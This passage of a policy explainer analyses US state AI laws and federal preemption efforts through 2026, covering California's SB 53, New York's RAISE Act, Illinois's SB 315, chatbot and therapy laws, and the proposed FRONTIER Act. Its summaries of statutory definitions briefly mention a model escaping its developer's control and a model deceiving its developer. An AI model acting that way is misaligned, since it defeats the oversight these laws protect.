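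Fu and Phillips-Robins use genetically modified food as their example of a single state provoking Congress. Vermont's law requiring labels took effect in July 2016, and later that month President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. No other state's law had taken effect, but about half of the other states had bills or ballot measures pending, and experts broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that an outlier state provokes Congress only if its rule has serious flaws and other states might follow it.

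### How often did Congress preempt without a federal rule?

In the six histories, Congress never preempted state law without federal rules to take its place. Those rules, which covered rates, disclosure, emissions or radiation, either came with preemption or already existed. Fu and Phillips-Robins also found that Congress typically replaces the state law it preempts.

The closest exception among their examples is the 1978 airline law, which barred states from regulating fares, routes and services while Congress was deregulating them at the federal level. Federal safety rules and antitrust law still applied. Another exception is the 1998 law that stopped states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access. Congress called it a temporary moratorium, renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016. A temporary ban on state AI laws might also last longer than planned.

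A federal replacement can also be much weaker than the state law it displaces, as it was in Vermont's case. In 2004, a few years before the mortgage crisis, a federal bank regulator exempted national banks from many state laws on mortgage lending. The existence of a federal rule is therefore little evidence that it protects people well. A common complaint in the other direction is that a single regulator can become a bottleneck. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn supporters of preemption about this, and critics say it has happened at the federal agencies that license medicines and nuclear reactors.

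### Which history does AI resemble?

Some supporters of federal AI rules think these comparisons are misleading. In an article published in early 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer point to a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. They think it mattered that farmers could raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest as before. They argue that AI developers can't divide their product this way, because even the richest can't afford to train a model to two standards, and a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour everywhere.

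This argument is good against laws that dictate how developers train a model, but weaker against most state laws on frontier models. New York's and California's mainly require developers to publish documents and assess risks, as Frazier and Thierer themselves say, and a developer can do this without training a model twice. Developers can also change how a model behaves in one state by adding filters or instructions after training. Frazier and Thierer also rely on an older comparison, to a 1981 ruling that stopped Iowa from banning 65-foot trucks that other states allowed, so their argument depends on AI being more like trucking than pig farming.

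Cars are probably the best comparison for AI models. In both industries, a few large companies design an expensive product for the whole country, and California has a big market and wrote rules early. Carmakers could accept two standards but not many, and AI developers might take the same position if states began to demand changes to the models themselves. Colorado passed its law on AI developers and users in 2024, so Congress would act around 2031 if it kept to the pace of the car rules, though AI is changing much faster than cars did in the 1960s.

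Nuclear power is a closer match for the risk that an AI model could help someone build a weapon, because the relevant expertise is federal in both cases. But the federal government owned nuclear technology from the start and could choose how much authority to give the states. Private companies developed today's AI models, and states have already passed laws on them, so Congress would have to take away authority that states are using.

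The duties that states currently place on AI developers look like the duty to send data-breach notices, because they take little extra work to repeat for another state. If states go no further, Congress may never face enough pressure to override their laws, and fifty similar laws could last for decades.

Most uses of AI resemble insurance, which is also a local business under state law. State insurance commissioners have already applied their old method to AI. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on how insurers should govern their AI systems, and many states have since issued it. Few other fields have a body like the NAIC. An employer that uses the same hiring software in thirty states, for example, has no equivalent to rely on. The insurance commissioners also needed decades and several threats from Congress to reach this level of coordination.

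State regulation of both cars and data breaches began with a California law. Other states then wrote different rules for cars, and carmakers asked Congress for relief. With data breaches, other states wrote similar laws, and companies complained but complied. AI developers are likely to behave in much the same way, so whether they turn to Congress depends a lot on how similar the states' AI laws are.

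## Do state AI laws conflict or converge?

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 and 99 the year before, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for companies. In 2026, lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, which lobbies for startups.

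The number of new laws seems to have stopped growing. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws from 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 from 39 states by the same date in 2025. Some legislatures, including California's, were still in session. Brennen's total for all of 2025 is 159 rather than 144 because trackers define AI laws differently, so it is safest to compare numbers from the same tracker.

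Most of these laws put no duties on companies that build or use AI. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) looked at 136 laws that states had passed by that November and found 26 (19%) with duties for private companies that build AI or use it in their business. Of the 136 laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes and 19 covered only the government's own use of AI. The 26 laws came from 13 states, including eight from California and four from Texas. All but five deal with a single trade or use, such as nursing titles, food delivery or software that sets rents. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* used a narrower list and found about 20.

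So an AI company has to obey dozens of state laws, not hundreds. Whether it can do that with one product and one set of procedures depends on what the laws require.

### Three laws for frontier developers

Three states have passed broad safety laws for developers of frontier models. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July.

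The laws share most of their definitions. All three use the 10^26 threshold for frontier models and reserve the heaviest duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. All three target catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

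| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Same | Same |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
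| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee who reported |
| Filing on who owns the company | None | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, plus a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

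The deadlines and penalties come from the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and most of the other differences come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A large developer can satisfy all three states with one programme if it follows the strictest version of each duty. It publishes one safety framework, which must cover the same ten topics in New York and Illinois. It publishes one report with each new model, which can be a section of the model's ordinary documentation. It reports incidents within 72 hours, hires an auditor every year and gives employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The rest is mostly paperwork, such as sending the same incident report to three agencies and renewing ownership filings in two states on different schedules.

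The difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline should rarely matter, because critical incidents are defined so narrowly. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it does so outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

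None of the three laws forbids anything that another requires. New York's allows a developer to black out parts of its published documents to comply with "any federal or state law", which should prevent some clashes with future laws elsewhere. All three let a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard if the state has approved it. Illinois allows this only if the federal standard requires independent audits too.

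Three governments will enforce these laws, however, and the laws require a large developer to follow its own published framework. One breach of the framework could bring three penalties, totaling up to $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. These sums are small for a company with revenue of more than $500 million (a first violation would take at most 0.6% of it). It would be more awkward for the company if California's officials decided that it had followed its framework and New York's decided that it had not.

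The state laws could also diverge over time. New York's regulator can write its own rules, and California's law provides for regular updates to its definitions. If California lowered its computing threshold and the other states kept theirs, some developers would have to work out their obligations in each state again.

### Chatbots, therapy and hiring

States differ more over how companies may use AI. Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, are the most active area of legislation. California and New York passed the first laws on them in 2025, and 14 more had followed by July 2026, six in states fully controlled by Democrats and eight in states fully controlled by Republicans. Brennen found that most of these build on the first two. They require a warning that the chatbot isn't human and a plan for users who talk about harming themselves.

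The details vary. California's law also requires operators to remind minors every three hours to take a break, and it exempts customer service bots and characters in video games. Laws with Republican backing are more likely to require strong age checks and a role for parents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the result as an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". An operator could satisfy most of these states at once by running a strict age check everywhere, but adults in the other states would then have to prove their age.

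Mental health chatbots are the clearest example of a product that can't operate in the same form in every state. Utah allows them, but bars their makers from selling what users tell the chatbots and gives a legal defence to makers that adopt certain policies. Illinois bars AI from talking with clients as a therapist would, and Nevada bars AI from providing mental health care at all. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some makers of therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for clearer laws.

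State laws on AI in health insurance differ in wording but require much the same thing. Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm, and Texas forbids automated systems from making the denial. An insurer that has a qualified person decide every denial complies with all three. States added at least six more such laws in the first half of 2026, including in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington.

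Most deepfake laws are easy to combine as well, because they prohibit something that few legitimate businesses want to do. Some also place duties on websites. Texas, for example, requires sites to remove a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a reasonable request. Different deadlines would be no harder to combine than those in the breach laws.

State policies differ most on discrimination. Illinois forbids employers from using predictive software in ways that discriminate against applicants, even indirectly, such as by using postcodes as a stand-in for race. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which the governor signed in 2025, prohibits only intentional discrimination, and a worse outcome for one group isn't enough to prove intent. The same hiring software might therefore be lawful in Texas but unlawful in Illinois.

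Colorado went further than either. Its 2024 act gave both developers and users of "high-risk" AI a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and insurance. It also required businesses using such systems to write impact assessments and developers to disclose their products' risks (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). The governor, Jared Polis, signed the act while asking legislators to rework it. In 2025 they postponed it until the end of June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a much narrower law based on giving people notice.

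In 2025, state legislatures considered about a dozen broad bills on companies that use AI, and none of those modelled on Colorado's law was enacted. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado has since retreated from its own law, so no state now has a broad law of this type, which removes one source of conflict between states.

### When obeying one law breaks another

For two AI laws to conflict outright, one has to require what the other forbids, and both have to apply to the same act.

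The second condition is harder to meet for most AI products, because a company can usually tell roughly where a user is. Even if Oregon forbade collecting proof of age, a company could ask for it in Texas and not in Oregon, though it would have to run two versions of its chatbot. The mental health laws don't conflict in this sense either, since Utah allows therapy chatbots but doesn't require anyone to offer one.

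A developer can't easily vary a model's training by state, however. Suppose one state required developers to train models to refuse certain political questions and another prohibited such training. Adding filters afterwards might not resolve the conflict if the laws applied to the training itself. No two states have passed laws that conflict in this way. The three frontier laws leave the choice of training methods to the developer, which is the main reason they are so easy to combine.

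The remaining effect of differing state laws is added cost, which can also amount to fragmentation if it is high enough. The therapy laws already come close to ruling out a single nationwide product, since a therapy app would be lawful in every state only if it did no therapy.

### Why legislatures copy one another

*Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, notes that state legislators often borrow ideas and text from other states. Borrowing saves work for legislators with small staffs, and a law is easier to defend against companies' lobbyists when the companies already follow it elsewhere.

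New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The governor then negotiated changes, and the amended act replaced the original text with one very close to California's. Connecticut copied only the whistleblower protection.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on companies that rent out computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier models and finds that the strictest state bills failed while the ones close to industry practice passed. Four measures appear in all nine: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and steps to reduce the risk.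 Early versions of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, and legislators added that requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but neither final text includes it.

The state laws converge partly because they follow what the largest developers were already doing. In its act, New York's legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic had also published a proposed transparency framework for legislators in 2025. Building on company practice has made agreement easy, and it also gives the companies some influence over how strict the common standard is. Illinois's audit requirement is the best evidence that states can still go beyond that standard. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting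 point.

### Is there a race to the bottom?

States also compete for investment, and one way to do so is to have looser rules. Justice Louis Brandeis complained in 1933 that states had competed for corporations by relaxing the laws on how companies operate. Economists call this a race to the bottom, and it follows the same logic as shirking.

Colorado looks like an example of a state weakening its AI law for fear that companies will go elsewhere. A state that regulates something alone has good reason for that fear. Governor Polis worried that the 2024 act would hamper new technology, and he said he would prefer a federal framework. But Colorado was also under pressure from Washington, including a federal lawsuit, and many people in the state thought the act was badly designed. Each of these explanations predicts a weaker law, so we can't tell from the retreat which is right.

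Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, argues that President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI laws, succeeded in weakening laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The dates don't fit this claim very well. Texas took most of the private-sector duties out of TRAIGA before the governor signed it, months before the order, and Colorado had already postponed its act when the order was issued.

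Brennen found no simple pattern among the states that held back from passing AI laws in 2026. By July, about 61% of the states under full Republican control had passed one, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. The states that had passed none stood to lose more federal broadband money on average, but that difference would reverse once California passed a law. Still, Brennen thinks the order may have steered states toward subjects it left alone, such as child safety and data centres.

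Data centres should be the best test of whether states race to the bottom, because companies can choose where to build them. States competed for them with tax breaks for about fifteen years. But in the first half of 2026, they passed 28 laws on data centres, many of which increased state control, and Washington and Maine withdrew some of the tax breaks. Voters' worries about electricity bills seem to have mattered more than competition between states.

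Frontier developers have less to gain from moving, because New York's act applies to any model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. A race to the bottom is more likely for rules that apply only where a company is based.

### What developers do about the strictest state

A strict state can also lead others to tighten their rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car standards. A company that already meets a strict standard in a large market may find it cheapest to meet that standard everywhere. It may then want other governments to adopt the standard so that its competitors have to pay to meet it too.

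The legal scholar Anu Bradford studied the same effect in EU rules and set out five conditions for it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020):

- The government controls access to a large market.
- It has the staff and expertise to write and enforce rules.
- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for that market.

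California meets the first two conditions fairly well. Its frontier law also applies based on where a developer's customers are, but it isn't the strictest, because New York requires faster reports and Illinois requires audits. Illinois has under 4% of the country's people, but a developer probably wouldn't stop serving the state to avoid an audit. The market size needed to make developers comply seems to depend on how much the rule costs them. Illinois can probably get a developer to hire an auditor, but the developer might leave if it had to retrain its model.

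The last condition separates the frontier laws from the laws on how AI is used. A developer has no reason to publish a different safety framework for each state, and an audit of its compliance can't be limited to one state. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore concludes that the three laws have become a de facto national standard, and Dunne expects developers to follow the strictest common rule wherever their customers are.

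The leading developers publish company-wide safety policies, and Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. This is weak evidence for a California effect, because several developers had such policies before any state required them. Twenty companies had also signed voluntary frontier safety commitments that date from a 2024 summit in Seoul. The state laws mainly discourage developers from dropping or breaking their policies. A developer that materially changes its policy must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

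Chatbots provide a better but imperfect test. In late 2025, just after California passed its chatbot law, the companion chatbot company Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, in California and well beyond it. The company was also facing lawsuits from parents, so it might have made the same decision without the law.

Companies have often withheld individual features instead. In 2018, Google left Illinois and Texas out of a feature that matched users' selfies with famous paintings, apparently because both states have laws on face data. Meta turned off some face filters in the same two states in 2022. Apple launched its AI features for phones in 2024 and kept them out of the EU until the following spring, citing EU competition rules.

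Dunne draws a comparison with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many companies applied worldwide but others did not. Shortly before it took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had contracts with its Irish subsidiary. Those contracts would have brought them under the GDPR. Companies often treat people differently according to where they live when they can do so cheaply, so strict rules on chatbots and face data will probably spread less than rules on safety documents unless legislatures copy them.

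### What does the patchwork cost?

The case against state-by-state regulation is strongest for small companies. Finding out what a law requires costs about the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand. If each additional state required $20,000 in legal work, twelve states would cost $240,000. That is 24% of annual revenue for a startup with revenue of $1 million, but about 0.05% for a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million. Engine makes this complaint on behalf of startups, which can face a dozen sets of obligations if they have users in a dozen states.

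Bills that never pass also cost money, because someone has to read 1,500 bills to find the few that matter. Changes to laws add to the expense. A company that prepared for Colorado's 2024 act paid for assessments that the state then stopped requiring. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that many state bills impose costs outside the state that outweigh the benefits inside it.

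Nobody seems to have measured the cost, which weakens this case. CCIA (2026) warned in December that inconsistent definitions, duties and enforcement can raise the cost of compliance, but its announcement gives no figure. Etemad's estimate for Canada came from a company that sells a remedy for the problem.

Cost estimates exist for state privacy laws, but they don't directly measure the cost of a patchwork of AI laws. A 2019 assessment for California's attorney general estimated that the state's new privacy law would initially cost companies with fewer than 20 employees about $50,000 each, and companies with more than 500 about $2 million. This supports the point about small companies, but it is a forecast for a single law, and the cost of a patchwork is only the extra amount a company pays because other states' laws differ from the first. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation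 Foundation, a think tank, projected that fifty different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That projection assumed all fifty states would act, but fewer than half had done so several years later.

A uniform rule can be burdensome too. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. The GDPR is a single law for the whole EU, so differences between countries' rules can't be the main explanation.

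Hayden, of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, replies that the patchwork hardly exists. Of 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, only 33 (12%) regulate developers or businesses that use AI, and they come from 12 states. Hayden must define these laws more narrowly than MultiState, which found 13 such states in 2025 alone. Hayden also thinks the laws show a growing consensus, which Congress could use as a model.

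The reply is a good answer to the claim that every state is going in a different direction, but it doesn't settle how much the laws cost, because one demanding law can cost more than a hundred bans on deepfakes. MultiState's 13 states include California, Texas, New York and Illinois, where about 30% of Americans live, so any company that sells nationally has to deal with them. Hayden's count also stops before the 14 new chatbot laws.

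Frontier developers have little reason to complain about inconsistency. The three laws that apply to them nearly match, and the most expensive duties fall only on companies that can easily afford them. A small company that makes a companion chatbot has much more reason to complain, because it may have to follow perhaps sixteen similar but separate laws. Yet the draft federal bill of June 2026 would have relieved the frontier developers and probably left most chatbot laws in place.

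## Can the US federal government displace state AI laws?

Congress can displace state AI laws but had not done so as of December 2026. President Trump wants to remove many of them but has no general power to do it. Since mid-2025, Congress and the administration have tried a moratorium, an executive order, lawsuits, an agency statement and several bills. The progress of each attempt depended partly on the Constitution and partly on whose votes its backers needed.

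### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, such a bill can't contain provisions that have little to do with the budget, and the ban looked like one. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made complying with the ban a condition of receiving money from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband connections, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

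Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. A compromise for a shorter ban collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had backed the ban voted against it once it was sure to lose. Still, the ban's defeat is the clearest case in AI policy of state politicians getting national politicians of their own party to back down.

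The moratorium also had a legal weak point. In 1992 Congress had forbidden most states to legalize sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to legalize it. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with New Jersey. Congress can regulate people and businesses, but it can't tell a state legislature which laws to pass or not to pass. This is the rule against "commandeering" the states. A federal law therefore preempts state law only if it meets two conditions:

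- It rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, such as the power over interstate commerce.
- It regulates private parties, rather than the states themselves.

Whether a federal law can displace state law depends less on its wording than on its effect. The 1978 airline law is phrased as an order to the states, but the Supreme Court accepted it because it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares. Supporters of the AI moratorium could have argued that it likewise gave developers a right to operate without state AI rules. Opponents could have answered that Congress had written no AI rules of its own, so the ban regulated only the states. Congress can avoid this problem by putting duties on developers in the same law, as the later bills do.

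### An executive order without a statute

In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws.

The order could not void any of these state laws. The Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, and a presidential order has the same force only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to issue it. For example, President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an International Court of Justice ruling on 51 Mexican prisoners, and Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not turn the ruling into binding domestic law on his own.

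So the order relies on other kinds of pressure. Trump directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once the programme has paid for connections. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices displaces state AI laws.

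The funding condition raises a different constitutional question, since the federal government may attach conditions to money it offers states but may not coerce them. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, which put less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget at risk. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, could have lost all their existing Medicaid money, which was over 10% of an average state's budget. Seven justices found this threat coercive.

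The broadband threat is closer in size to the highway case. The leftover funds came to roughly $21 billion, or about $420 million per state. For an average state, that would be a one-time loss of around 0.7% of annual spending.

A better objection is that Congress never wrote the condition. It created the broadband programme in 2021 without mentioning state AI laws, and a president normally can't add conditions to money that Congress has already granted. Conditions must also be clear when a state accepts the money and related to the programme's purpose. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, point out that broadband funding has no traditional link to AI regulation. But they worry that the coercion rule may not help states much here, because courts developed it to review conditions in statutes.

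In July 2026, the FTC proposed a statement on implied preemption, in which an existing federal law displaces state laws without expressly mentioning them. Under the theory sketched in the order, a state law that made developers alter a model's truthful answers would conflict with the FTC Act, which forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company could not obey both.

That argument would be sound against a state law that required false answers, but not against a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident, because neither changes what a model tells its users. The FTC Act has also coexisted with state consumer protection laws for decades. Courts don't have to accept an agency's opinion about preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the drug regulator's claim that its labelling rules displaced state lawsuits, partly because the agency had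 not consulted the states first. The FTC could avoid that mistake by taking the states' comments seriously, but its statement would still need support in the statute.

### The suits against Colorado

Of these tools, only lawsuits can invalidate a state law without Congress, because courts can strike down laws that violate the Constitution itself. In spring 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI act as unconstitutional. Ko and Stroud report that xAI cited Trump's order and that the Justice Department joined the suit. Colorado's legislature replaced the act in May, before it took effect. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a law that no longer exists, so the case is a poor test of how state AI laws would fare.

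The order also tells the task force to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not burden it too heavily even when Congress has done nothing. A court applies this rule in steps:

1. It asks whether the state law discriminates against businesses from other states. If so, the law almost always fails.
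2. If the law treats everyone alike, the court weighs its costs and benefits. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the law fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

In *Pike*, Arizona wanted a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000, and the Court considered this far too heavy a burden for the small benefit of publicity. But a heavy effect on other states is not enough on its own to invalidate a state law, as the Court made clear in 2023 when it upheld California's rules on pork.

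California's law on frontier models would probably pass a test that weighs its burdens against its benefits. It applies to developers wherever they are based, and many of those it burdens most are Californian. Writing and publishing a safety framework costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the benefit, an earlier warning of a catastrophe, could be large. The task force would have a better chance against a state that made developers retrain their models. Even then, a judge would have to weigh a cost in dollars against a benefit in safety, which judges dislike doing.

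### Does federal pressure work anyway?

A federal threat can stop a state bill even if the threat would fail in court. Ko and Stroud call this "managed federalism", in which states keep their formal authority but the administration makes it expensive to use. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that left states some of their traditional powers and no longer threatened their funding. Ko and Stroud see this as only a change of tone, because the December order remained in force.

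Their best example is Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed safety and transparency duties for AI developers. A committee approved the bill unanimously, but federal officials and companies opposed it and it failed. Ko and Stroud had also talked with Arizona legislators about a proposal to require labels on misleading AI-generated media. They write that interest stopped after the order. They also refer to reports of similar effects in Missouri and Louisiana.

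Other states went ahead with AI laws. New York finished its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier law in July. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked for a veto. All three states faced the same threat to their broadband money as Utah did.

Ko and Stroud anticipate this objection. They argue that states may drop bills aimed at developers while they keep regulating other uses of AI, so the number of new laws can hide a selective effect. That is a reasonable warning, but New York and Illinois passed exactly the kind of law the administration wanted to deter.

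The difference between the two groups of states looks partisan. Republicans control the legislatures in Utah, Arizona, Missouri and Louisiana, while Democrats control those in New York, Illinois and Connecticut. A Republican legislator who defies a Republican president risks losing the president's support, which a Democrat never had. If that is the explanation, party matters more than the money, and the pressure would ease if a Democrat became president. This explanation also fits the theory of safeguards, in which parties protect the states poorly when the same party governs at both levels.

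The evidence is thin, though. Companies lobbied against the Utah bill at the same time as federal officials, so their effects can't be separated. Republican legislatures might have rejected duties on developers even without the order. Colorado is also hard to interpret, because it is a Democratic state that retreated but had begun to do so before December 2025.

Deterrence is also hard to challenge in court, because when a legislature drops a bill, there is no law for a court to rule on. A state would have to sue over the order itself, and Ko and Stroud note that its citizens have no standing to do so.

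### From a three-year ban to a federal floor

Two members of the House proposed preempting state AI laws in exchange for federal obligations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, eventually agreed, and on 4 June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act.

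The 269-page draft came days after Trump signed an order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the draft as a way to turn the leading state laws into national standards. Large frontier developers would publish safety plans, submit to audits and report incidents to both federal and state regulators.

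In return, Section 121 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to the text quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The wording supports that reading for the laws' core duties, since a safety framework governs how a company assesses and tests a model while building it. It is less clear whether Section 121 would cover a report that a developer must publish when it releases a model. A state ban on AI therapists would survive because it regulates use.

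Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Within a week, a leading House Democrat had also undercut the draft, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

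The sponsors then moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations. A developer's duties grow with its size, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*:

- All frontier developers publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
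- "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
- "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also hire a federally licensed organization to assess continuously whether they keep catastrophic risks acceptable.

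These duties are stricter than California's in some respects. California leaves audits optional and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the federal penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would be much narrower than the June draft but, unlike that draft, would have no end date. States would keep their general laws, child-protection laws, rules for businesses that use AI and rules on government purchases. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the narrower scope led Public Knowledge, a consumer group, to move from criticism to support.

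Commentators disagree about what the clause would do to laws that already exist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* interprets it as barring states from passing new laws. Trahan's July summary says the clause targets closely related state laws, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

The word "new" favours the first reading, at least for SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. A court would give the bill's words more weight than a sponsor's summary. But "new" could also mean any duty beyond the federal ones. That would fit the bill's purpose better, since in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promises a uniform standard in place of a patchwork of state rules.

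The Illinois legislature created an audit duty in 2026 that starts in 2028. If Congress passed the July text in 2027, a court would have to decide whether the duty was "new", since it would already be law but not yet bind anyone.

Both readings leave some state rules in place. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas. New York's filings on who owns a developer probably do too, because ownership has little to do with catastrophic risk.

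The bill had two further gaps. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that nothing tied the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duty to publish, perhaps because it compels speech, the ban on state rules could remain permanently with nothing to replace them. The remaining ban might then face the same *Murphy* objection as the 2025 moratorium, but developers could rely on it until a court decided. The second gap was timing, because the bill gave a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write several of the rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, whose statement Capitol Releases reproduces, supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

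The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

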